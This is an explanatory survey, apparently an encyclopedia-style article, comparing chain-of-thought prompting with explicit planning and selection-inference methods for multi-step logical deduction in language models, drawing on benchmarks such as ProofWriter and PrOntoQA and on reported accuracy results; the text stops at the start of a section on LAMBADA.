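# Explicit planning versus chain-of-thought prompting for multi-step deduction in language models: accuracy, cost and checkability

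## What a multi-step deduction problem asks of a language model

Multi-step deduction is deciding whether a statement follows from a set of facts and rules when doing so requires several linked inferences. Computer programs have done this since the 1950s for problems in formal notation. Language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can attempt it on problems in ordinary English, but researchers disagree about how best to get them to do it. In the simplest method, chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out one chain of reasoning before its answer. Other methods split the work into separate requests, look ahead through possible continuations before committing to a step (explicit planning), or leave the search to an ordinary program.

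A prompt is the text that a person or program sends to a model. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model call is one request, with its own input and output. A prompt for a deduction problem can be simple. The one in *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (2026) contains an instruction to act as a careful logician, a list of premises, a true-or-false query, and a request for step-by-step reasoning with the truth value alone on the last line.

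### A small problem

Here is a complete problem, with invented words so that nobody can answer it from general knowledge:

- Max is a wumpus.
- Every wumpus is a tumpus.
- Every wumpus is a rompus.
- Every tumpus is a yumpus.
- Every rompus is a lempus.
- Every lempus is bright.

Is Max bright?

The six sentences are the theory. The first is a fact and the other five are rules, meaning sentences equivalent to "if P then Q". "Max is bright" is the goal, the statement to prove or disprove. Every step in the proof uses the same pattern of inference, modus ponens, in which "a is a g" follows from "every f is a g" and "a is an f". In logical notation, g(a) follows from ∀x(f(x) → g(x)) and f(a). So Max is a wumpus, therefore a rompus, therefore a lempus, and therefore bright.

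That is three inferences in a row, so the problem has a depth of three, also called three hops. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) assign depth zero to a statement already in the theory, because it only has to be looked up. When a true statement has several proofs, they use the depth of the shallowest one.

The first step is the difficult one. Two rules apply to a wumpus, and both give true conclusions, but "Max is a tumpus" leads only to "Max is a yumpus", after which no further rule applies. A fork is a point like this, where several next steps are valid but only some lead to the goal. The tumpus and yumpus rules are distractors, sentences that the proof does not need.

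Depth and forks make different demands on a model. Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, separate them with a measure they call lookahead, the smallest number of rounds of breadth-first search needed to tell the right next step from the wrong ones. Each round extends every open branch by one step. For Max the lookahead is three, because "bright" turns up only in the third round. Without the rule "Every wumpus is a tumpus", the proof still has three steps, but the lookahead drops to one because there is nothing left to choose. A chain of a hundred rules without a fork is very deep but needs no foresight, though the model can still make a mistake at any step.

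### Forwards and backwards

Forward chaining is one of two classic ways to search for a proof. It starts from the facts, applies whatever rules fit, adds the conclusions to the theory and repeats until it reaches the goal. On the wumpus problem, the first round gives tumpus and rompus, the second gives yumpus and lempus, and the third gives bright, so the reasoner draws five conclusions but needs only three of them.

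Backward chaining starts from the goal and looks for what would prove it. The only rule that ends in "bright" applies if Max is a lempus, and the only rule that ends in "lempus" applies if he is a rompus. He is a rompus if he is a wumpus, and the theory states that he is a wumpus. Working backward avoids the fork here, but partly by luck. If the theory also included "Every zumpus is bright", a backward reasoner might try to prove that Max is a zumpus, which nothing in the theory supports.

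Kazemi, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *LAMBADA*, argue that backward reasoning generally suits language models better. When rules have several conditions, a forward reasoner must find the right combination of facts and rules. The number of combinations grows fast, and each new conclusion adds a sentence to the theory. A backward reasoner can compare the current goal with the rules one at a time. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, acknowledge a related weakness in their own forward-chaining system, which works by "proving everything possible and only then looking for the answer". The theories in their deepest test set have nine or ten derivable conclusions on average and 21 at most. Deriving them all takes an ordinary program very little computation, so the weakness matters less there than in a system that needs a separate model call for each conclusion.

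Some goals can be neither proved nor disproved from the theory. If the question were "Is Max loud?", a forward reasoner would have to draw every possible conclusion to establish that the theory leaves it open, and a backward reasoner would have to exhaust every line of sub-goals.

### Two ways to go wrong

Suppose a model writes that Max is a tumpus, that every tumpus is a lempus, and that Max is therefore a lempus. The second statement is not in the theory and does not follow from it, so the step is invalid. Suppose instead it writes that Max is a tumpus and therefore a yumpus. Both steps are valid, but they bring the proof no closer to "bright". Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, call the first step onto such a branch misleading because its premises belong to the correct proof but its conclusion does not.

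The two failures need different remedies. Checking each step against the theory will catch the invalid step, but not the steps that lead to "yumpus", which all pass. A model has to look ahead to avoid those steps, or backtrack to recover from them.

Saparov and He measured both failures in InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of 2022. On five-hop problems with invented categories, 93.2% of the steps it wrote were valid by the strictest standard and 5.9% were invalid. In the failed proofs, however, the first departure from the correct proof was far more often a valid step onto the wrong branch than an invalid step. In one example, the model had to decide whether Alex was hot, and had correctly deduced that Alex was a dumpus. The rule "Every dumpus is not hot" would have finished the proof. The model instead took a misleading step, applying the rule that dumpuses are vumpuses, and continued to numpus.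 With no rule to take it further, it invented one, that numpuses are jompuses, then returned to a category it had already visited and ended with "Alex is feisty. True".

That model is long obsolete, and the balance may have shifted since. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) tested 24 models released since late 2024 on machine-checkable proofs. They found that frontier models often had a surprisingly good overall strategy but still wrote faulty individual steps, including steps that the same models rejected when shown them in isolation. This is nearly the reverse of the 2022 result, though the comparison is loose because the newer problems use a much richer set of inference rules than modus ponens.

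### The test sets

Three collections of problems supply most of the evidence on these methods.

ProofWriter, by Tafjord and colleagues, grew out of the earlier collection by Clark and colleagues. A program generates small theories in formal logic, works out everything that follows from them, and turns the result into English with templates. Questions need up to five hops. Rules can have several conditions, so a proof is often a tree rather than a single line. In one example, Charlie is blue, therefore kind, and therefore young. The rule that makes him quiet requires both that he is young and the separate fact that he is big. One version of the collection uses the closed-world assumption, under which anything the theory does not prove counts as false. The other uses the open-world assumption, which adds a third answer, Unknown, for goals that the theory neither proves nor disproves. Kazemi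 and colleagues point out that there is no natural chain of reasoning to write for an Unknown goal.

Saparov and He built PrOntoQA, the collection that the wumpus problem imitates. Its problems need one, three or five hops and use only modus ponens. They use invented categories because world knowledge helped a great deal. With real categories and true statements, InstructGPT did no worse at five hops than at three, since it could use world knowledge to skip steps. With invented categories, and with the sentences in the reverse order of the proof, its accuracy fell to about chance at five hops.

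PrOntoQA also blocks a shortcut by adding a sentence that gives an unrelated category the opposite property, such as "Every zumpus is not bright". Otherwise, in a theory like the one about Max, the word "bright" would appear in exactly one rule, with no "not", and a model could answer "true" without reasoning about Max. InstructGPT got nearly every label right on problems that allowed this shortcut.

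For EntailmentBank, introduced in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021), trained annotators spent about 600 hours writing proofs for 1,840 grade-school science questions. Each proof shows how the answer follows from simple statements of fact. The proofs average 3.2 steps and range from one to 17. One version of the task gives the solver only the sentences that the proof uses, and a harder version mixes in 15 to 20 distractors. The standard of inference is looser, since a step counts if a person would typically draw the conclusion. For example, "an animal's shell is usually hard" and "something hard can be used for protection" support the conclusion that the shell is for protection. This makes the problems closer to everyday reasoning, but it also makes the validity of a step easier to dispute.

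### Right answers and right proofs

Label accuracy is the share of problems on which the final answer is right, whatever the reasoning. Proof accuracy is the share on which the written proof is correct. The two measures can differ widely when a problem has only two or three possible answers.

Kazemi and colleagues give an example from ProofWriter in which a model reached the right answer through an incorrect proof. The goal was "The bear likes the cow", and the given facts included that the bear likes the dog and needs the cow. PaLM 540B, a large Google model of the time, answered "true", but its chain of thought wrongly listed the goal as a given fact. The answer follows from two rules that the chain of thought omitted. The dog is young and blue, so by one rule it likes the bear. The other rule is that if someone blue likes the bear, then the bear likes the cow. Kazemi and colleagues also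 checked 50 problems from the deepest part of ProofWriter on which the model's chain of thought had ended in the correct label. Only 28% of the chains were correct proofs.

The models get more labels right than luck alone would produce, partly because the wording of a goal hints at its label. In the version without Unknown goals, statements containing "not" are mostly false and the rest mostly true, so a model can score well by reading the goal and ignoring the theory. Adding the Unknown goals removes much of that clue. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) still uses the two-answer format. It tests two current small models, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, on five-step ProofWriter problems with 250 provable and 250 disprovable goals, and scores only the final label.

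The gap between answer accuracy and proof accuracy also tends to widen with depth. Tafjord and colleagues compared their system with PRover, an earlier system trained to produce both an answer and a proof. At depth one, PRover got 99.0% of the answers and 93.1% of the proofs right. At depth five, it still got 99.3% of the answers right, so checking only the answers would have missed the drop in correct proofs to 65.1%.

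However, Saparov and He found across 48 experiments with PrOntoQA that label accuracy followed proof accuracy quite well, provided they counted proofs leniently and let the model skip steps. They concluded that labels are an adequate measure of reasoning. Both findings can hold because the most obvious shortcut was removed from PrOntoQA but not from ProofWriter, and how well labels measure reasoning depends on how carefully the test set was built.

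Studies also measure proof accuracy differently. Tafjord and colleagues require an exact match with a reference proof. Saparov and He accept any proof containing a path of acceptable steps to the conclusion, even if the model also wrote invalid steps. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, translate each written step into formal logic, test it with an automated theorem prover, and sort the right answers into four groups according to whether every step holds and whether the steps form a complete proof. Both criteria matter because a chain can consist entirely of true statements without establishing the goal. Zheng, Li and colleagues found that reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, produced more coherent chains than general models with similar answer accuracy.

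### What is in dispute

*Explicit Planning Helps Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) makes the most direct case for planning. It argues that a system which examines where each candidate step leads will pick out the useful facts early, and that its reasoning will be easier to interpret. Four questions bear on whether this is right.

1. Does planning help more as proofs get deeper? Deeper problems can hide their dead ends further away, which favours looking ahead, but a system that looks only two steps ahead cannot see a dead end at the fifth.
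2. What does it cost? Simulating the future of every candidate step multiplies the work, and the same budget might do as much good if it went on sampling more ordinary chains of thought.
3. Do reasoning models already do this for themselves? If they try branches and back out of them inside one long chain, a separate planner may have little left to add.
4. Can anyone check the steps? A written proof may be checkable, in that a person or program can test each line, without being faithful, in that the lines reflect what actually produced the answer. The chain about the bear and the cow fails the first test at its only step, and nothing in its text shows whether the model reached "true" by that step or by some other route.

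## The case for a single written chain of thought

A language model produces each sentence from the text so far, including sentences it has already written, such as "Max is a rompus". People who think a single continuous chain is enough for multi-step deduction start from this fact. They argue that a capable model can write a proof as it would write any other long answer, without a separate system to pick facts, score steps or search.

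### Prompting with and without examples

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method using worked examples. Its prompt for arithmetic had eight solved problems followed by a new one. In one of the eight, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The solution works out that two cans of three make six balls, and that five plus six is 11, before it gives the answer. A large enough model follows this pattern and writes out its own working for the new problem. Researchers call this few-shot prompting because the prompt includes a few examples.

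For the wumpus problem, the examples would be similar puzzles with their proofs. The model should then write the three-step proof about Max, followed by the answer "true".

Wei and colleagues argued that a chain of thought lets a model spend more computation on problems with more steps, and that chain-of-thought prompting could in principle work on any task that people can solve in language. The method needs no extra training. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems, it more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models. On problems with a single step, it raised accuracy very little or lowered it. Models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than when they answered directly.

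Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that a chain of thought can improve accuracy without worked examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, then made a second call that gave InstructGPT its own chain and asked for the final answer. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Prompts with eight worked examples did better, at 93.0% and 48.7%. The added sentence also raised accuracy from 31.3% to 52.4% on a logic task that involves tracking three objects as people swap them, but it produced no gain on commonsense questions.

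### Why writing the steps down helps

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which produce each token by passing the input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer works on all positions in the text at once, so the model can do many calculations in parallel, but the number of layers limits how many it can do in sequence. Deduction requires sequential steps, since a model can't apply the lempus rule to Max before establishing that he is a lempus.

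Writing out steps lifts the limit set by a fixed number of layers, because the model runs through all its layers again with each intermediate conclusion as input. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, compared transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision, answering directly, can solve only problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. If it first writes T intermediate tokens, it can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can compute, provided that the size of its internal representations grows with the logarithm of the input length. Li and colleagues also trained transformers on tasks that seem to need serial work, such as repeated squaring. A few layers were enough when the models wrote a chain of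 thought, but without one they needed a great many layers or failed.

The chain also has to be long enough. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, a theoretical paper from 2023, covers directed graph connectivity, the problem of whether a path of arrows leads from one point to another. The wumpus puzzle has the same form, with categories as the points, rules as the arrows, and a possible path from "wumpus" to "bright". Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer still cannot solve this problem in general if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. It can solve more kinds of problems if the number of steps grows in proportion to the problem's size.

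These theorems concern what a suitably built transformer could compute. They don't establish whether training produces such a model, or which inference a real model will choose when several are possible. They do show that a single chain of thought can contain a search. A model could write out all five conclusions that follow from Max being a wumpus, including "bright" and the dead ends.

Wei and colleagues ran two experiments that rule out simpler explanations. In the first, the model printed as many dots as there were characters in the equation it needed, then answered. It did about as well as with no chain, which fits the theory because dots carry no intermediate result for the next step to use. In the second, the model wrote its reasoning after its answer. The benefit disappeared again, so the chain does more than activate relevant knowledge.

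*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that models can reach right answers even when the reasoning in the worked examples is invalid, as long as the examples keep a coherent structure. It also reports that small changes in wording can strongly bias the answers.

### Adding votes

The chains in these early experiments came from greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next token. One bad choice early on can then ruin the rest of the proof. Self-consistency reduces this risk by sampling many chains, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and taking the most common final answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 chains for each question, which raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each answer by the probability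 the model assigned to its chain made almost no difference, because right and wrong chains had similar probabilities.

The method relies on right chains agreeing more often than wrong ones. That is plausible in arithmetic, where mistakes can produce many different wrong numbers, but a true-or-false question has only one wrong answer. Suppose a model takes the tumpus branch, which is a dead end, in 60% of its chains about Max and correctly proves "true" in the rest. If it guesses evenly between "true" and "false" at the dead end, 70% of all chains end in "true", and a vote over 40 of them will nearly always be right, even though most of the chains contain no proof. If it always concludes "false" there, only 40% end in "true", and extra samples make the wrong answer more likely to win.

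Voting can still help when there are only two possible answers. It raised PaLM's accuracy from 75.3% to 81.6% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several unstated steps. But voting works only when enough of the chains already reach the right answer, because it cannot make a model choose the right branch.

### Putting a plan at the top

Another modification asks the model for a plan. In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined a sample of 100 arithmetic answers produced with "Let's think step by step" and found that 12% were wrong because the model left out a step. They replaced that sentence with "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan to solve the problem", followed by an instruction to carry out the plan step by step. GPT-3's average accuracy across six arithmetic datasets rose from 70.4% to 72.9%. A longer version, which also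 told the model to list the relevant quantities and calculate intermediate results, reached 76.7%.

The model writes the plan and the solution in one greedy chain without comparing the plan with any other, so despite the name, this isn't explicit planning in the sense of searching ahead. For the wumpus problem, the plan might be to find out what Max is and then follow the rules until they reach "bright", which is sound but applies equally well to the tumpus branch. The plan might instead be to go from "wumpus" to "rompus" to "lempus" to "bright", but that is already the proof, so the model would have had to solve the problem before writing the plan. A plan can help a model that forgets steps, but it does little for one that can't tell which step to take. None of the ten collections that Wang, Xu and colleagues used tests deduction from a supplied theory.

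### The objection from forks

Saparov and He found that InstructGPT was weakest at choosing which proof step to take. Their study is the main evidence against relying on a single chain, and it is strong because they could inspect each proof closely. A program had generated the PrOntoQA problems from a simple grammar, so another program could turn the model's sentences back into formal logic and test them one at a time. It checked whether each step followed from what came before, whether it applied a rule exactly once or skipped ahead, and whether its conclusion belonged to the correct proof. Each of the 48 experiments had 400 questions, and every prompt included eight worked examples.

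InstructGPT's steps were mostly valid, and its first mistake was usually a valid step onto the wrong branch. In smaller models of the same family, the first mistake was more often an invalid or skipped step. So at the time, increasing model size improved individual inferences faster than it improved the choice between them.

InstructGPT sometimes returned to the correct proof after a misleading step, but the longer it stayed away from it, the less likely it was to return. Avoiding these failures wouldn't have required much foresight. In the example about Alex, the model took the wrong branch one step from the end of the proof.

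Saparov and He then tried two obvious remedies, each on 100 five-hop problems. The sentences were in reverse proof order, which had reduced accuracy to about chance. Ordinary prompting had produced correct proofs 54.5% of the time.

- For self-consistency, they sampled 40 chains for each problem. The result was 56%.
- For depth-first search, they changed the worked examples so that some of them followed a wrong branch, reached a dead end and went back. They hoped the model would learn to do the same. The result was 55%.

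Neither difference is statistically significant, but with only 100 problems, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the test could have missed a moderate improvement. Saparov and He also used an unusual voting method, combining whole proofs weighted by probability, whereas Wang, Wei and colleagues had counted final answers.

In a problem about whether Polly is angry, the model gave the tokens of a wrong chain a higher average probability (about 98%) than those of the correct chain (about 95%). The correct chain reached the rule "Yumpuses are angry" and stopped there. The wrong chain went past that rule to further categories and ended by inventing a rule that made Polly not angry. Sampling more chains, or searching for the most probable one, won't help if the model assigns the wrong proof a higher probability. Saparov and He concluded that reasoning systems might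 need better search strategies, possibly including partly symbolic ones.

### The reply: train the model to go back

The depth-first prompts demonstrated backtracking, but InstructGPT's training had never rewarded it for backtracking well. Defenders of the single chain can now point to models trained with such rewards, including o1, an early reasoning model presented in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). According to OpenAI, reinforcement learning taught o1 to correct its mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones and try a different approach when the current one fails. Its accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent on each problem.

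OpenAI published few details of the method. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, explained its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Training began with a base model, which had learned to predict text but had no special training in reasoning. A template told it to write its reasoning first and its answer afterwards. One round then went as follows:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to a question, each with its own chain.
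2. A program checked each final answer, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or running code on test cases. It gave a reward for a correct answer and another for following the format.
3. The training algorithm compared each reward with the average for the group. The score for an answer, called its advantage, was its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.
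4. The algorithm adjusted the model to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with limits on how far the model could move in one update.

If four of the 16 answers are correct and all follow the format, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so rare successes on difficult questions have a large effect on the model. The program doesn't grade the steps, so a chain that follows the tumpus rule, finds nothing beyond "yumpus", and returns to "rompus" gets the same reward as one that goes straight to the goal. A chain that stops at "yumpus" and gives a wrong answer gets no accuracy reward.

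Over 10,400 updates of 32 questions each, the model's chains of thought grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. Without being shown examples, it began to check its work and explore alternatives. At one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. Its accuracy on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The DeepSeek team suspected that reasoning patterns set by humans would limit what the model could discover, and wrote that "we simply provide it with the right incentives". This is probably the best argument against building a planner around a model, because a hand-designed procedure could hold back a model that has learned a better one.

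That first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, produced chains that were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company first trained on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. It then ran more reinforcement learning with a reward for staying in one language, trained on selected examples, and finished with reinforcement learning that also covered helpfulness and harmlessness. The language reward slightly lowered performance, but the company accepted this to make the chains easier to read.

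Competition mathematics isn't deduction from a stated theory, so these scores support the reply only indirectly. A chain full of "wait" and second attempts may look like a search without being a systematic one. And because the reward depends mostly on the final answer, an invalid proof that ends in the right answer earns full marks. On a true-or-false question, a guess would be right half the time.

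Outside help still improved the accuracy of o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. On AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one sample per problem, 83% with a vote over 64 samples, and 93% when a separately learned scoring function, a kind of verifier outside the chain, ranked 1,000 samples. Voting also raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score from 77.9% to 86.7%.

### What "think step by step" still adds

If models now reason without being told to, the instruction to do so should matter less. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), the last large survey from before reasoning models became common, gives a baseline. It covers 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought prompts and direct answers from 110 papers. The average gain from chain-of-thought was 14.2 percentage points on symbol manipulation, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logical reasoning, the category that includes PrOntoQA. On everything else,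 accuracy went from 56.1% to 56.8%. The paper's own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern, and worked examples in the prompt no longer gave much advantage over the bare instruction.

Sprague and colleagues also separated planning a solution from carrying it out. By planning they meant turning the question into a formal expression, such as a set of equations, rather than choosing between branches of a proof. Most of the benefit of chain of thought came from carrying out the solution, but a symbolic solver did this better than the model's written steps. They also noted that the comparison with direct answers favors chain of thought because it uses more computation.

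Ordinary chat models such as Llama 3.1 already write out their steps when given a reasoning problem. Reasoning models go further, and Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, measured what the chain-of-thought instruction adds to them. They tested four reasoning models on MATH, a set of competition problems, and also ran three of them with the reasoning section forced to stay empty.

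| Model | Reasoning left empty | Normal reasoning | Normal reasoning plus "think step-by-step" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 25.9% | 80.9% | 80.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 71.6% | 85.8% | 84.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 65.5% | 64.9% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 90.4% | 91.6% |

Writing a chain of thought raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy by 55 percentage points, but instructing it to write one made no difference. The instruction helped slightly more with recalling facts, by an average of 0.8 points over two sets of trivia and search questions. Ma and Hewitt take this as a sign that training on mathematics and code teaches models to reason about those subjects and leaves some room for improvement elsewhere. GPT-5.2 doesn't quite fit that account, since the instruction helped it as much on MATH as on recall.

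Some developers still recommend asking models to reason step by step. The official guidelines for the smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1 and for QwQ, another reasoning model, call for adding "Please reason step by step" to mathematical questions, and *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) followed them. The recommended sentence also tells the model how to mark its final answer, so it would be useful even if the request to reason had no effect.

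More detailed instructions don't seem to work much better on logic problems. In *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues (2025) gave models puzzles about truth-tellers and liars and told them which strategy to use, such as making an assumption and looking for a contradiction, or building a chain of implications. The models often complied. Phi-4, a general model, built chains of implications in 61% of its answers when told to and in 12% when left alone. Its accuracy hardly changed, at 49.0% with the instruction and 47.2% without it. A small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 scored 63.4% with no assigned strategy and between 61.4% and 63.0% with one.

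At least one of the four strategies gave the right answer on 82.9% of the puzzles for Phi-4 and 90.1% for the reasoning model. Some of this success is probably luck, because four attempts at a puzzle with few possible answers will often include a correct one. Accuracy was much lower when choosing among the attempts without knowing the answer. A majority vote across the strategies was right on 54.9% of the puzzles for Phi-4. On harder puzzles, which involve assigning people and pets to houses, the vote was right on 27.9%, compared with 27.3% when no strategy was used.

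## The case for separate calls that select facts and draw conclusions

In a single chain of thought, the model controls the proof even when the prompt assigns a strategy. The modular approach gives that control to an ordinary program, which divides the work into small steps, makes a separate model call for each one, and decides what text each call receives.

*Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) tested DeepMind's Gopher language models on 50 tasks that involve logic. The models did fairly well when a conclusion followed in a single step, but worse as problems needed more steps or included irrelevant facts. On the 38 multiple-choice tasks, the largest model, with 280 billion parameters, averaged only 13.6% above chance, and extra size helped less than it did on other language tasks. If a model can manage each step but not the sequence, a program could control the order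 of the steps and use the model only to carry them out.

### Selection-inference step by step

The method that Creswell and her co-authors built works in rounds. Here is the first round on the wumpus problem, supposing that it goes well:

1. The selection call receives a few worked examples, the theory and the question "Is Max bright?" The model may not write its selection freely. Instead, it assigns each of the six sentences in the theory a probability as the next piece of text, and the program takes the most probable one, say "Every wumpus is a rompus". The program adds that sentence to the prompt and has the model score the sentences again, which gives "Max is a wumpus".
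2. The inference call receives those two sentences and some worked examples of single inferences. It doesn't receive the question or the rest of the theory. The model writes "Max is a rompus".
3. The program adds this conclusion to the theory, which now has seven sentences.

In symbols, if C_t is the theory at step t and f_t is the new conclusion, then C_{t+1} = C_t ∪ {f_t}. The experimenters set the number of rounds in advance, and the conclusion of the last round is the answer. In the Max example, three correct rounds give the answer "Max is bright".

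The selection call can only choose existing sentences because, when Creswell and colleagues let the model write its selections freely, it often made up facts. InstructGPT's invented rule that numpuses are jompuses could not appear in such a selection. The inference call doesn't receive the question because a model that knew it could write "Max is bright" without using the selected sentences. Without the question, the model has to work from the selection, which supports the claim that the written steps produce the answer. The split also makes each task smaller, and the same two tasks work for a proof of any length.

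However, the restrictions don't guarantee valid steps. If the selection were "Every rompus is a lempus" and "Max is a wumpus", the model might still write "Max is a lempus", and the program would add that to the theory without checking it.

The method can recover from some irrelevant steps because the program never deletes anything from the theory. In one example, the question was what colour Greg the lion is. The model first drew the irrelevant conclusion that swans are often gray, then the useful one that lions are often white. But each irrelevant step uses up a round. With three rounds for Max, a first step to "tumpus" leaves only two, for "rompus" and "lempus", and the final conclusion doesn't answer the question.

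### The ten-task result

Creswell and colleagues tested the method on ten of their 50 tasks. Five came from bAbI, a collection of very short stories and puzzles with questions such as where John is now. The other five used ProofWriter problems, one task for each depth of zero, one, two, three and five. Every prompt had five worked examples, and an answer counted as correct only if its text matched the correct answer.

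| Method | 7 billion parameters | 280 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 2.94% | 31.19% |
| Chain of thought | 41.32% | 44.03% |
| Selection-inference | 58.75% | – |

With selection-inference, a small model beat a model 40 times its size that used chain-of-thought prompting. The small model also solved every problem in bAbI's deduction task.

The 2.94% score for direct answers makes the improvement look larger than it was. When the small model scored a list of possible answers instead, it got 57.31% right without any written reasoning. Guessing raises multiple-choice scores, but a gap that large suggests that many of the direct answers failed because of their wording. Chain of thought is a fairer baseline, and the same model gained 17 percentage points over it.

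Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a particular task, raised accuracy on the ProofWriter problems from 57.93% to 78.95%. It also showed that selecting facts was harder to learn than drawing conclusions from them. The inference model passed 99% accuracy after 300 training updates, while the selection model had 40,000 updates and still did worse on problems that needed more steps. Creswell and colleagues wrote that the early selections in a deep proof are hard because they require planning. Using separate calls separates selection from inference, but the model still has to select facts without looking ahead.

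### Deciding when to stop and which proofs to keep

The original method had no test for whether a proof was finished and no way to compare partial proofs. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022) added both, using fine-tuned models with seven billion parameters.

The first addition, called a halter, determines when to stop and which answer to return. After each inference, a model receives the question and the latest conclusion, and outputs whether the question can now be answered. "Max is a rompus" isn't enough to determine whether Max is bright, so the program would start another round. Once the output is yes, the model receives a second prompt with the conclusion and the possible answers, but not the question, and picks the answer that best matches the conclusion. For ProofWriter, a simpler version does both jobs in one prompt. If the program reaches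 its limit on rounds, it returns "Unknown". On ProofWriter, nearly all the answers other than "Unknown" were correct.

The second addition was a value function, a kind of verifier that scores partial proofs. It is a language model trained to label the latest step "correct" or "incorrect", and the score is the log probability it assigns to "correct". The correct training examples came from reference proofs. For incorrect examples, Creswell and Shanahan replaced a supporting sentence with a random one from the theory and let the inference model draw whatever conclusion it could. They counted a step as correct only if it was valid and on the shortest proof. By that standard "Max is a tumpus" is incorrect, so the value function is trained to judge whether a step leads toward the answer as well as whether it is valid.

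The scores guide a beam search, which keeps several partial proofs at once. The program samples P first steps and keeps the best B. It then samples P continuations for each of those, scores all B × P, keeps the best B again, and continues until every proof has halted. With B set to two, the program could keep both the tumpus branch and the rompus branch of the wumpus problem. It would then reach "bright" through the rompus branch even if the scores did not show which branch was better.

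Search made little difference to one-step ProofWriter problems, where accuracy was already 98.3%, but it raised accuracy on five-step problems from 38.4% to 63.4%. With a value function trained on EntailmentBank's science questions instead, five-step accuracy was still 61.7%, so the scoring didn't depend on training with ProofWriter proofs.

The same experiments give weaker support for splitting selection from inference. Creswell and Shanahan also trained a model to write proofs without the split and gave it the same kind of halter. On five-step problems, this model scored 44.6% without search, better than selection-inference, but 56.8% with search, which was worse. On EntailmentBank questions with distractors, it scored higher even with search, 76.2% to 72.9%, although it made up facts in 40% of those problems and selection-inference made up almost none. Most of the improvement on deep problems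 therefore came from search, and the split mainly kept made-up facts out of the proofs.

The value function scores the proof written so far without simulating later steps. It can also fail to penalize needless repetition. In the highest-scoring ProofWriter proof, the model derived "the rabbit needs the rabbit" three times in a row. Creswell and Shanahan attribute this to repeated steps in the training proofs.

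### Repetition and the growing theory

Kazemi and colleagues ran selection-inference on PaLM 540B, a much larger model than the one the method was designed around. On five-hop PrOntoQA problems, selection-inference did worse than a program that always gives the more common answer.

One reason selection-inference missed proofs was that it repeated conclusions. In five-step ProofWriter problems where a proof existed but it had answered "Unknown" after five rounds, all five conclusions were different in only 29% of cases. In 7%, the model had drawn the same conclusion five times, and in another 10% it had reached only two distinct conclusions.

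The design makes it likely that the model will select the same facts again. After the first round on the wumpus problem, "Every wumpus is a rompus" and "Max is a wumpus" are still in the theory. If they were the most probable selection before, they may well be again, and the program doesn't forbid choosing them twice. *LogicTree* (He and Roy, 2025) adds that each round starts from the whole enlarged theory instead of continuing from the latest conclusion, so the model has no fixed point from which to look for the next rule.

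Kazemi and colleagues criticize forward reasoning in general for the growing number of combinations of facts and rules it must choose from, and this also applies to selection-inference. Their example has seven facts about Anne and five rules for being white, each with two conditions. Only three of the 105 ways to choose two facts and one rule prove that Anne is white. Selection-inference avoids searching all 105 by choosing one sentence at a time, but it can't undo a bad first choice. If it starts with "Cold, red people are white", it can't complete the proof, because Anne is cold but nothing in the theory implies that she is red.

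On PrOntoQA, later inferences were less likely than earlier ones to belong to the correct proof. Kazemi and colleagues attribute this to the growing theory. It might also be because a proof that takes a wrong branch tends to continue along it. Their measurement covered only failed proofs and doesn't separate the two explanations.

### LAMBADA: starting from the goal

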